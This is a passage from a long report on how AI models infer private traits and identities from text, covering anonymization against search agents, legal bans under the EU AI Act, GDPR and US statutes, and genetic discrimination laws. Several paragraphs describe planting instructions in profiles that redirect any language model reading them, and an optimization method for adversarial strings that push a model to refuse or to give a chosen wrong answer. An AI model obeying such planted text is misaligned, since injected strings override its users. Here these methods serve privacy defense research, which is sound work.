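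Rewriting a text to protect one person can also leave others exposed. When Oh and colleagues ran the loop on court judgments with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the rewriter, it protected 47% of the facts about the person who brought the case, but only 36% of the facts about everyone in the document. On the same judgments, GPT-4.1 protected 67% of all the facts when instructed to redact a list of personal details, and 36% when used in the loop. On short online texts, the loop did better, protecting 87% of the facts to redaction's 80%. An organization choosing a method should therefore test it on its own kind of document.

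### Rewriting against an agent that can search

An AI agent with web access can combine clues that look harmless to a model working from the text alone. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tests defenses on 53 real interviews from the Anthropic collection that an agent had already matched to a specific person or small group. The paper's own method, AURA, first has a web-connected model list the details that could identify each interviewee, beyond the usual attributes such as age and occupation. It then masks the passages that contain those details, drafts several sets of replacements, and picks the version that leaks least, breaking ties in favor of the one that loses less content.

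Li and colleagues also tried rewriting with differential privacy, a formal guarantee that here requires replacing words partly at random. They attacked every version with three agents. They measured each version's usefulness by counting how many combinations of facts about an interviewee and findings from the interview a model could still recover.

| Method | Interviewees still identified, of 53 | Research content kept |
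| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking with a Microsoft tool | 26–40 | 96% |
| Loop by Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |
| Random word replacement, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59% |

AURA did best among the methods that left a usable text, and most of its privacy advantage seems to come from the longer list of details. When the researchers restricted it to the eight standard attributes, the agents identified 3–14 people. The researchers caution that stronger attackers may find clues that these three agents missed. The risk is serious for published text, because nobody can recall the copies when a better model appears.

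Wen and Li got less reassuring results with a wider range of attackers. They took 143 of their mock interviews in which at least one of twelve model configurations had identified the interviewee, and attacked them again after applying different defenses. Without any defense, the configurations identified 75.1% of the interviewees on average. Masking lowered this to 62.0%, and masking followed by paraphrasing lowered it to 45.9%.

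The average understates the danger, since an adversary can pick the best model or try several. After masking, 85.3% of the interviewees were still identified by at least one configuration. The models' expressed confidence could also help the adversary judge which answers were right, since in the full set of interviews, the six strongest configurations were right in 89–97% of their high-confidence cases.

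### Making a model guess wrongly

A defender can also plant false clues. Wen and Li replaced identifying details in the interviews with plausible but false ones, which reduced average accuracy to 34.2%, the lowest for any change to the text. Every attacker failed on 44 of the 143 interviews. Several models flagged contradictions between the false details and the remaining true ones, but attributed them to transcription errors and kept their original candidate.

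False details may make an interview useless for research and can harm strangers. When the right name appeared in a model's search results but the model gave another answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

Another approach leaves the facts unchanged and targets the software that reads them. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*, added text to personal profiles that acts as an instruction to any language model processing the page. This stopped strong models from extracting details such as names and phone numbers. Attackers were left with older methods such as keyword search, which are less effective but are unaffected by planted instructions.

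Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, combine rewriting with planted text. The writer applies both parts before posting. The first, called TRACE, refines the loop by Staab and colleagues:

1. A small open model, Llama 2 7B, reads the text together with a question about the attribute. The software records how much attention the model pays to each word just before answering and lists the highest-scoring words, usually ten.
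2. A second model guesses the attribute and writes out its reasoning step by step, quoting the words that support each step.
3. A rewriting model receives the word list and the reasoning and changes the passages they point to.
4. The process repeats until the guess becomes unsure or the text stops changing, with a limit of five rounds.

The second part, RPS, adds a short string of characters to the text to make the attacker's model decline to answer. The software starts with a handwritten string, swaps a few pieces at random, and keeps a change if it raises the probability that the model's answer will begin with "I". Once that probability is high enough, the software searches in the same way for a string that makes the next word "cannot" or "apologize". Some models go on to answer anyway, so a variant called MPS instead searches for a string that makes the model give a particular wrong answer,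 such as the wrong sex.

The table shows how often each model correctly guessed attributes from a set of synthetic comments, with GPT-4o as the rewriter. RPS and MPS need the probabilities the attacker's model assigns to each word, so Yan and colleagues could apply them only to models with open internals.

| Attacker's model | No defense | Loop by Staab and colleagues | TRACE | TRACE with added string |
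| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7% | 23.1% | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.2% | 23.1% | 21.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1% | 18.7% | 18.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 49.7% | 21.9% | 18.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.5% | 22.1% | 18.9% | 4.4% (MPS) |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.6% | 27.1% | 25.1% | not possible |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 25.7% | 26.7% | not possible |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 26.3% | 23.8% | not possible |

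Nearly all of the large reduction comes from the added string. TRACE alone did only slightly better than the older loop on this data set, and slightly worse against GPT-4o. Its lead was larger on a second synthetic data set, where it cut GPT-4o's accuracy to 33.9%, compared with 41.9% for the loop.

The near-zero scores overstate the protection. They count a refusal as a failed attack, but an attacker who guessed at random whenever the model refused would still be right about 13–14% of the time. The writer also has to anticipate which model the attacker will use. A string that Yan and colleagues tuned on three Llama models also kept attack accuracy below 7% on two other Llama models, but they had no way to tune one for GPT or Gemini. In their tests, attackers who expected the defense and cleaned the text first raised their accuracy against RPS alone from 1.7% to as much as 27.4% on Llama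 2 7B, and from 0% to as much as 33.9% on Llama 3.1 8B. All of the models in the table are now well behind the best available.

The effect on usefulness is mixed. A model rated TRACE's text 86.7 out of 100, close to the loop's 88.3. In one example, TRACE changed a comment by a "bloke in Montreal" about his love of James Bond films into one by a person in a city who liked famous movies. The model then guessed that the author was a woman, but the comment no longer mentioned Bond, so other fans would have had no reason to reply. RPS keeps the original words and scores 98 for similarity of meaning, but it adds a string of odd characters that readers will see at the end of the post.

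### Training a model to refuse

Having a model refuse to make sensitive inferences shifts the work of protection from the writer to the model's developer. This could protect people who have never heard of these risks, without anyone having to make their own writing worse. But a request to infer something about a person often looks ordinary. A doctor and an insurer might ask a model the same question about the same notes, so a developer that blocks the insurer's request also blocks the doctor's.

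Models rarely refuse such requests. Li and colleagues openly asked three attacking models for the interviewee's identity, and none refused. Wen and Li added an instruction not to identify anyone. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, lower than with any change to the text, but the effect varied widely by model. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave the right name. Gemini 3.7 Flash still gave it in 50.3% of cases, and Llama 4 Maverick was slightly more accurate with the instruction than without it.

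In 58% of the answers that withheld the name, the model still described distinguishing details such as the person's job, employer or research area. In 37% of them, the name had already turned up in the model's searches. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a perfect score, had retrieved the right name for 62% of the interviews, and anyone who could read its search log would have found those names there.

The system's operator adds such an instruction, so an adversary who operates the system will leave it out. Refusals that a developer trains into a model are harder to avoid, but they do not stop a determined user.

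Freely downloadable models weaken this option further. A company that offers a model through its own website can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and tighten the rules later. Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer can neither see the requests nor take the model back. Downloadable models can also be among the most accurate at the task. Wen and Li found two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, among their five most accurate configurations, all of which identified 47–48% of the full set of interviewees. Defenders benefit too, because they can use downloaded models to rewrite private text on their own machines.

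### Why no general block exists

Every measure so far either leaves some clues behind or destroys the text, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they couldn't learn without it. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can meet a formal version of this standard.

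Her example concerns Terry Gross, an American radio host. Suppose Gross considers her exact height a secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out her height. If the average is 5 feet 6 inches, she is 5 feet 4. Neither the hint nor the average reveals much about her height by itself. Staying out of the database would not have protected Gross, because the inference works whether or not she is in it.

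The general proof follows a similar pattern. Statistics are useful only if they tell people something they could not have predicted, and that new information can serve as a key. Someone can then always construct a second piece of information that is harmless on its own but reveals a secret to anyone who has the key. Statistics with random errors added still work as a key as long as they are accurate enough to be useful.

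The proof shows that such outside knowledge could exist, but not that anyone has it. Cheap AI agents that search for it make this more of a practical problem. A designer can still block a particular inference by a particular adversary, but has to make assumptions about what else that adversary knows.

Dwork responded to the impossibility result by proposing a weaker promise, differential privacy, which limits the extra risk that a person runs by taking part in a database. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let M be a procedure that publishes statistics with some random noise. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

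**probability that M(D) is in S ≤ e^ε × probability that M(D′) is in S**

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the privacy guarantee. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 1.105. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) describes Dwork's insurance example, in which an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover Gross. The presence of her record will not significantly affect her chances of coverage. If the insurer had a 10% chance of refusing her without her record, the chance with it would be at most about 11% at ε = 0.1.

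The promise does not cover what the insurer can infer from everyone else's records. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, an article written in a dispute over the US census, illustrates this with smoking. Because medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, anyone who learns that Mr. S smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer. A differentially private study would hide whether Mr. S took part and what his record contained, but its general finding would still apply to him. He would face the same conclusion, and possibly the same higher premium, even if he had refused to take part.

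As its title suggests, the article does not count this as a breach of privacy. There is a good reason for that position, since a rule against such conclusions would also rule out learning that smoking is dangerous. Han and Wang object in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* that accurate reasoning from other people's records can disclose private facts about an individual. Their objection matters more to someone trying to protect Mr. S from an insurer, because he loses money whether or not the inference counts as a breach. Similarly, an AI model trained with differential privacy, so that no one person's data affected it much, would still connect an ultrasound appointment with pregnancy.

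Differential privacy can be applied to one person's text, as in the random word replacement that Li and colleagues tested. Such a text contains no other people's data to mask the author's, so the noise has to obscure the content itself. This is why the strictest setting prevented every identification but kept none of the research content.

### Where blocking still works

Blocking an inference works best when nobody collects or publishes the data behind it. The search agents that Wen and Li tested identified the person in 91.2% of cases when the right name appeared in their search results, but no configuration retrieved the name for more than 53.3% of the interviews. Keeping a revealing page off the web may therefore protect someone better than disguising the text that an agent starts from, unless a model has already learned the page's contents.

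Blocking an inference can also work within a single system whose operator wants the protection. A hospital that provides an AI assistant to its staff can choose the model, remove fields from the records, write the instructions and inspect the search logs. None of this stops an outsider with a different model, but the hospital controls what the outsider can get. The choice of model also matters. Under the privacy instruction, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting named nobody correctly and retrieved the right name for 18% of the interviews, compared with 62% for Gemini.

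Refusals probably deter casual users, such as someone who is curious about a colleague and asks an ordinary chatbot. They may give up after the first refusal because the answer is not worth much effort. None of these studies tested how often that happens, since all of them measured attackers who did not give up.

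## Forbidding the inference by law

A law against the inference may still deter someone who finds a way around a model's refusals, but only if they might get caught. In 2014, President Obama's science advisers doubted that anyone could police an inference that leaves no outward sign. So the practical test for such a law is who could notice a breach, which might be the person concerned, a regulator, a consumer group or nobody outside the firm.

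### Two bans in the EU's AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of sensitive inference. The first ban forbids selling or using a system that sorts individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data is data that software extracts from features such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. This ban does not cover inferences about health, disability, pregnancy or genetic risk.

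The ban explicitly exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as image collections, and the categorizing of biometric data in law enforcement. The Act's preamble gives the example of police sorting images by hair or eye color. The definition of biometric categorization also excludes minor features that are strictly necessary to another commercial service for technical reasons, such as a shopping site's tool for previewing a product on the customer's face.

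The second ban covers systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban protects job applicants as well as employees. A call center may use voice analysis to track anger in its customers but not in its staff. The guidelines do not count pain and fatigue as emotions, so a system that detects a tired driver is legal. The medical exception is narrow and does not cover tools for spotting burnout among employees.

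The Commission also reads the emotion ban as limited to biometric data, such as images of a face, although the article does not mention that limit. Under this reading, the ban does not stop an employer from using a language model to infer a worker's mood from her chat messages. The first ban is also limited to biometric data, so it does not cover a model that infers someone's religion from a contact list, as the one in the phone study did.

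Both bans apply to vendors as well as users, which gives them their best chance of working. A company that sells emotion detection for job interviews has to advertise it, where regulators, journalists and competitors can see it. General-purpose models weaken this advantage. A recruiter who uploads a recorded interview and asks how anxious the candidate seemed probably breaks the law, but no specialized product exists to draw attention to it. The candidate knows about the recording but not the question. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but a regulator would need a reason to investigate before imposing one.

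### Sensitive data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much broader because it applies whether or not biometrics or AI are involved. Article 9 prohibits processing data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also prohibits processing genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation. The article has ten exceptions, including explicit consent, medical care and data that people have manifestly made public themselves.

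The EU Court of Justice ruled in August 2022 (case C-184/20) that the prohibition covers data that reveal a trait only indirectly. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The director of an environmental organization refused to file one. The form asked for the name of the declarant's spouse or partner, and the court held that a reader could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from that name. Publishing the name therefore counted as processing sensitive data.

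Two later rulings broadened this interpretation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that it does not matter whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 it held that a customer's order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data, even if the customer might be buying them for someone else. By the same reasoning, a calendar entry with the word "Ultrasound" would probably count as health data even if the appointment was for a relative's knee.

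Fines for breaching Article 9 can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The insurer in the earlier example gained $584,000 from a cheap classifier. If a euro is counted as equal to a dollar, the expected cost of a €20 million fine would exceed that gain if the insurer's chance of receiving it were above about 3%.

Whether the chance is that high depends on who can see the processing. In C-184/20 the director knew exactly what the commission would publish. In 2020, technical testers hired by the Norwegian Consumer Council found that Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people, was passing users' data to advertising companies. Norway's data protection authority decided that being a Grindr user is itself information about sexual orientation, and fined the company 65 million kroner in 2021. The testers could catch this because the data left the phone,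 but they could not have seen a conclusion that a company drew on its own servers.

For that situation, the GDPR lets anyone make an access request for the data an organization holds about them. Some firms store inferences in customer profiles, and a request may reveal them. But if a manager asks a chatbot about an employee, reads the answer and closes the window, the firm may have no record to find, and the employee has no particular reason to ask for one.

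### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. A leaked draft would have largely undone the court's approach. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that the draft limited sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a trait. A statement such as "I am Muslim" would still have been protected, but a pattern of visits to a health clinic would not.

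The Commission dropped that change before publishing the proposal. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reports that Anu Talus, who chairs the umbrella group of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved".

The published proposal adds two exceptions to Article 9. One would let sensitive data remain in AI systems where removing them would take disproportionate effort, and the other would allow more use of biometrics to verify someone's identity. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) argues that these changes would weaken protection for both explicit and inferred sensitive data. But the first exception mainly concerns sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally in training. An employer who used the finished model to infer a colleague's religion would still be processing sensitive data without a valid exception.

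The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026), they accepted the use of sensitive data for AI training and biometric verification, with new safeguards. White does not mention a return of the "directly reveals" wording. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

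The final negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. That date may slip, because the Swedish business confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* in December 2026 that talks in Parliament had paused over a split within the European People's Party, Parliament's largest group. For now, the 2022 ruling stands and the text of Article 9 is unchanged.

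Some less prominent proposals would affect who can notice a breach. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes one that would excuse organizations from giving a privacy notice in certain limited situations, and another that would define when an access request is an abuse of rights. In a joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities welcomed a definition but wanted it to depend on abusive intent. They did not want to penalize people who request their data for purposes other than data protection. A worker who suspects discrimination, for example, wants the data for an employment claim. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports a study by the European Trade Union Institute concluding that the package would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

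### Inferred data in US states

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and states differ on whether an inferred trait counts as sensitive.

| State | How the law treats inferences | What a business must do | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Inferences that a business draws to build a consumer profile are personal information | Disclose them on request, and let consumers limit some uses of sensitive information | A privacy agency and the attorney general |
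| Colorado | State rules define "sensitive data inferences" about race or ethnicity, religion, health, sex life, sexual orientation and citizenship | Get consent first, with a narrow exception | The attorney general and district attorneys |
| Washington | Health data include facts that a business derives from non-health information, including by machine learning | Get consent unless the data are necessary for a service the consumer requested | The attorney general and consumers themselves |
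| Virginia | Sensitive data are data "revealing" a listed trait, with no mention of inference | Get consent | The attorney general |

California's right to limit the use of sensitive information applies only when a business collects or processes the information to infer characteristics about the consumer. A shop that stores a customer's religion to deliver a religious book need not offer the limit, but one that uses the same record to build a profile must. The law thus regulates the act of inferring, and proving a breach requires showing the firm's purpose, which outsiders rarely see.

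In March 2022, California's attorney general concluded that consumers who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to the inferences it generated internally, although the business can keep its algorithm secret. This made these inferences easier to discover, but consumers still have to guess which business to ask.

Colorado's privacy rule has an exception that can make the rule harder to enforce. A business may make a sensitive inference about anyone over 13 without consent if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and the business uses the inference for nothing else, shares it with nobody and deletes it within 24 hours. Prompt deletion limits later misuse, but it also removes the record that an investigator would need to check whether the business met the other conditions.

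These laws also miss some of the adversaries with the most to gain. The Colorado, Virginia and Washington laws don't protect people as employees or job applicants. Colorado and Virginia exempt financial institutions, including many insurers, that are already covered by a federal financial privacy statute.

### Whether categories of data still make sense

All of these laws single out certain kinds of information for stronger protection, and legal scholars disagree about whether that can continue.

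Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, argues that machine learning undermines the idea that people should control their own data. First, innocuous data can produce sensitive conclusions, so nobody can anticipate which data to protect. Second, a firm can find a pattern in many people's records and apply it to someone who never supplied any, which creates what she calls "information that might be about you". Control over their own records does not help that person. She would instead regulate the relationships among the organizations that collect data, the organizations that process them and the people affected.

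In *Data Is What Data Does* (2023), Solove extends the argument to the categories themselves, arguing that the lists of sensitive data are arbitrary and their boundaries blurred. His main point is that most ordinary data can be used to infer a sensitive trait, so a law that protects data capable of revealing such traits must protect nearly everything. Most organizations would already be breaking that law. He concludes that regulators can learn little from the nature of a piece of data, and that the law should respond to how someone uses it and to the resulting harm or risk.

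Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, reject the premise that AI can infer "everything from everything". Privacy nihilism is their term for giving up on data categories because of that premise. Their main objection is "conceptual overfitting", which means forcing a complex trait to fit available data that have little to do with it.

One of Engelmann and Nissenbaum's examples is a well-known study that claimed to find markers of depression in Instagram photos. The researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire and share their pictures, then trained a model to connect the scores with the photos' colors. A clinician would also interview the patient, take a medical history and look for causes, so Engelmann and Nissenbaum doubt that the model detected depression in any useful sense. They also criticize chains of inference. One study inferred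 how someone was walking from a phone's motion sensor, then inferred an emotion from the walk. Errors compound in such chains. If each of two steps were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, both would be right only 64% of the time.

They also don't accept a high accuracy score as proof that a model works. Developers choose the test data and the cut-off, and nobody can say whether 72% accuracy at guessing political orientation from a face is enough. For contrast, they point to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. It learned from structures that biologists had been depositing in a shared database since 1971, and it built on a mature theory of what it was predicting.

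This criticism is strong for inferences from faces, photo colors and motion sensors, but much weaker for newer systems that infer from text. A model that infers a pregnancy from an ultrasound appointment relies on a clue anyone would recognize as relevant. The evidence for these systems is also better, since the volunteers in the dossier study judged the conclusions about themselves. The EU's bans on biometric inference therefore mostly cover the methods with the weakest scientific basis and leave out inference from text, where recent gains have been large.

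A weak scientific basis doesn't remove the motive to infer, either. As the insurer example showed, an imprecise classifier can still be profitable.

Even so, inference is far from limitless, and people who post little remain hard to identify. But Solove's argument requires only that legislators can't tell in advance which ordinary data will reveal a trait, and better models have made this harder to predict.

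Categories therefore fail as a way to sort the data that go into an inference. If a calendar, a contact list and a shopping history can all reveal a pregnancy, a special rule for "pregnancy data" must either cover all of them or miss most of the problem. Categories still work for conclusions, because a law can forbid an employer to infer pregnancy from any source. Colorado's rules come close to this for the businesses they cover. Solove's alternative, a rule against harmful uses, also needs categories, because it has to identify the traits that an employer may not hold against someone.

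Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that inference undermines any law that relies on data type alone, and they want regulators also to consider who is using the information and for what purpose. This part of their argument is stronger than their doubts about AI. A clinic that infers a pregnancy from a calendar in order to schedule a scan is doing something quite different from an employer who makes the same inference. But purpose is harder to observe than data type, so a better-designed rule may also be harder to enforce.

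Solow-Niederman's case against individual control has become stronger, because in the study by Wang and colleagues, people who tried to spot what a short comment revealed did only slightly better than chance. Her remedy has become weaker, because it depends on separate organizations whose dealings can be traced through contracts and data transfers. An insurer can now buy access to a general-purpose model and do the analysis itself. The model's provider may still hold a log of the requests, but if the insurer runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no second organization is involved.

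### When employers lose a fact

"Ban the box" laws, named after the tick-box on job application forms, stop employers from asking about criminal records until later in the hiring process, but they do not forbid employers from guessing. Strahilevitz warned in 2008 that employers who couldn't see an applicant's criminal record would use race to guess whether the applicant had one. Economists have measured the effects of these laws.

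Agan and Starr tested this in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect there in 2015. The applicants' names signaled whether they were Black or white, and the researchers assigned felony convictions at random. Employers that had never asked about records were not affected by the laws and served as a comparison group.

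Employers who asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. Among employers whose forms had the box, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards. Agan and Starr think employers were relying on an exaggerated idea of how much conviction rates differ by race. The random assignment and comparison group make this strong evidence about callbacks for entry-level jobs in two places, but it does not show how many people eventually found work.

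Doleac and Hansen studied employment itself in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (2020). Using the Current Population Survey, a monthly US household survey, for 2004 to 2014, they compared changes in employment in places that had adopted the laws with changes in places that had not. For Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the laws reduced the probability of having a job by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. Many of these laws applied only to public employers, which makes such a large effect on overall employment harder to explain.

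Burton and Wasser re-examined that result in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* and corrected errors in how the study had coded the laws. The estimate from the Current Population Survey barely changed, but the much larger American Community Survey no longer showed a detectable effect, and the difference between the two surveys' estimates was statistically significant. Craigie (2020) also found no sign that the laws harmed young minority men, and estimated that the laws raised the chance of public employment for people with convictions by about 30%. Rose (2021) followed some 300,000 people with criminal records and found that a 2013 Seattle law had a negligible effect on their jobs and earnings.

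The shift in callbacks is therefore well established, but the effect on overall employment is still disputed. Research on a related policy is consistent with Agan and Starr's findings. Bartik and Nelson found that when states barred employers from checking applicants' credit histories, the rate at which Black job-seekers found work fell by roughly 7% to 15%.

Better inference would change whom such a law harms. Employers who guess by race turn away many people without a record. If they could easily find actual convictions, they would have less reason to guess, so Black applicants without a record would regain some of their chances, but the law would no longer protect applicants who have one. Accurate inference about pregnancy would likewise shift the harm from young women in general to those who are pregnant.

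Ban-the-box laws are unusually easy to enforce because every applicant can see whether the form has a question about criminal records. But applicants could not see employers guessing instead, and it took thousands of fictitious applications to detect this.

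## Forbidding the use: discrimination law and genetic statutes

Ban-the-box laws regulate a question on a form and leave employers free to guess the answer, whereas a ban on use regulates the decision itself. Its drafters must choose which trait to protect, which decisions and actors to cover, what exceptions to allow, how large to make the penalty and who may complain. Legislatures in the United States, Canada and Australia have made these choices differently for genetic information, so comparing their statutes shows fairly clearly what each choice does.

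### Proving disparate treatment

Most bans on use are aimed at disparate treatment, which means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. The difficulty lies in proving "because". Occasionally a claimant has direct evidence, such as an email in which a manager refuses to promote a woman whose father died of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. More often she has none, and American courts then usually follow a method that the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973):

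1. The claimant shows that she has the trait, was qualified for the job and lost it in suspicious circumstances, for instance because the employer rejected her and kept looking for someone with the same qualifications.
2. The employer gives a lawful reason, such as a poor interview.
3. The claimant shows that this reason is a pretext, for instance by pointing to someone without the trait who interviewed just as badly and got the job.

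This works well enough for traits that an employer can see. If the trait is hidden, the claimant must also show that the employer knew or believed she had it. A worker who told her manager about her pregnancy can usually show this, but a worker whose pregnancy a model inferred from her calendar probably can't, because she doesn't know about the inference.

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) eases the problem by banning the acquisition of genetic information. The federal regulations treat an internet search that is likely to turn up genetic information as a request for it. An employer that used an AI agent to compile a dossier on an applicant, including her relatives' illnesses, would probably breach that rule even if it then hired her, though she would still have to find out about the search to challenge it.

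A drafter should also protect people who don't have the trait. In the insurance example, 86% of the refused applicants were not carriers, so a law that required proof of carrier status would give them no claim. Australia's disability discrimination law avoids this problem. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Genetic discrimination in life insurance underwriting* explains that the law covers disabilities people may develop because of their genes and disabilities others merely think they have.

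The strength of a ban also depends on how it words the link between genetic information and the insurer's decision. A model act before the National Council of Insurance Legislators, a US body that drafts laws for states to copy, would have stopped life insurers from cancelling cover based "solely" on genetic information. Prince (2025), a law professor who commented on the draft, thought this put the industry's position first. An insurer could satisfy such a rule by finding a second reason, such as the applicant's weight. California's new act forbids adverse decisions that rest on genetic information "in whole or in part". Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a law-firm blog, reports that Australia's ban goes further and applies even if the information had no effect on the result, so a regulator need only prove that the insurer used it.

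### The choices in five genetic laws

The table compares the main choices. The Illinois row describes the state's Genetic Information Privacy Act, which will also protect biomarkers (measurable signs of disease in the body) from 1 January 2027.

| Law | Decisions covered | Main exception | Largest penalty | Who can act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US: GINA, 2008 | Health insurance and employment | Several for employers, such as overhearing a family illness by accident | For employers, $300,000 in damages per worker, besides lost pay | Workers, after filing a charge with a federal agency; government agencies |
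| Canada: Genetic Non-Discrimination Act, 2017 | Any contract or supply of goods or services | Written consent | C$1 million fine and five years in prison | Prosecutors |
| Australia: 2026 act | Life insurance | Favorable results that the applicant volunteers | 5,000 penalty units | The financial regulator; consumers, through a complaints body or disability law |
| California: AB 1798, 2026 | Life insurance and disability insurance other than health insurance | Favorable results in the medical record | $100,000 per knowing violation, plus other penalties and damages | The insurance commissioner; the person affected |
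| Illinois: act as extended to biomarkers | Employment and health insurance | Favorable results that the person volunteers to a health insurer | $15,000 per intentional violation, or actual damages if higher | The person affected |

GINA's most serious gap is that it does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, which the Society of Actuaries' *Innovation and Technology* describes as generally a matter for state law. California's AB 1798, signed on 30 September 2026, fills part of the gap. Its text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1798* (2026), covers life insurance and disability insurance that replaces income when someone cannot work, but does not name long-term care insurance. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2799* (2026) would extend that state's act to life, disability and long-term care insurers, but it was still waiting for a Senate vote in February.

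Australia's act covers only life insurers, though they remain liable if they outsource the assessment of applicants. It applies to decisions made from 8 October 2026, so people who already pay more because of a test result gain nothing unless they and the insurer agree to change the policy. Jane Tiller, a public health researcher at Monash University, told a Senate inquiry that these customers face an unfair choice between keeping a policy with a discriminatory surcharge and applying again when they are older and perhaps less healthy. Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, a chapter of the inquiry's report, records her evidence and urges the government to deal with existing policies.

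Exceptions for good test results matter most to people with a worrying family history, which life insurers in Australia and California may still count against them. A man whose father had Huntington's disease, for example, can pay an ordinary price if he discloses a negative test. But as more people disclose good results, those with the same family history who stay silent will increasingly be people with bad results or no test. An insurer could then charge more for the family history alone. Both laws forbid insurers to consider whether a particular applicant has had a test, but neither seems to rule out such a general price increase.

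Canada bars anyone from requiring a genetic test or its results as a condition of a contract, and companies need written consent to collect or use results. Rud and Uberoi (2025), in *How Old Are You, Actuarily?*, point out that clients who don't know their rights may feel they have to agree. They add that only the person tested has to consent, so an insurer might use a mother's result to set her son's premium.

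Australia also limits what reaches the insurer. An insurer "solicits" protected information if it asks for that information or for a kind of record that includes it, such as a complete medical file. The industry has objected that doctors may send protected results unasked, and the Council of Australian Life Insurers (2026) requested a safe harbor for insurers that receive them in good faith. California lets insurers receive a result in a medical file as long as they don't use it, a rule that is more convenient for doctors but harder to enforce.

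The size of the penalties depends on what counts as one violation. In the insurance example, the insurer gained $584,000 by refusing 575 people, so with a 5% chance of being caught, only a penalty above $11.7 million would deter it. California's administrative penalty for a knowing violation is between $15,000 and $100,000, and a court can add between $1,000 and $10,000. If each refusal were a separate violation, the total would be between $9.2 million and $63 million. The lower total would deter the insurer only if its chance of being caught were above 6.3%, and the higher total only if that chance were above about 0.9%.

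In Australia, 5,000 penalty units come to A$1.65 million at the late-2024 value of A$330 a unit, which the government adjusts for inflation. That would deter the insurer if each refusal counted as a separate breach, but not if the whole scheme counted as one. The regulator can also issue fines without going to court. The Australian Treasury's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026) defends setting some of these at half the maximum, so that they do not become "a cost of doing business". The life insurers' council opposes these fines, arguing that they are meant for minor, frequent breaches, while it expects breaches of the ban to be rare and serious.

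None of these penalties would touch the insurer in the example, however, unless the law's definition covered what its classifier produces.

### Four items against five definitions

Suppose the company deciding about a woman has four pieces of information. The first is a test result showing that she carries a harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The second is that her mother and aunt had breast cancer when they were young. The third is an AI model's prediction, based on her purchases, that she probably carries the variant. The fourth is an estimate of her biological age from DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA that change with age. Rud and Uberoi report that insurers have embraced such estimates, since people whose bodies seem older than their years tend to have worse health.

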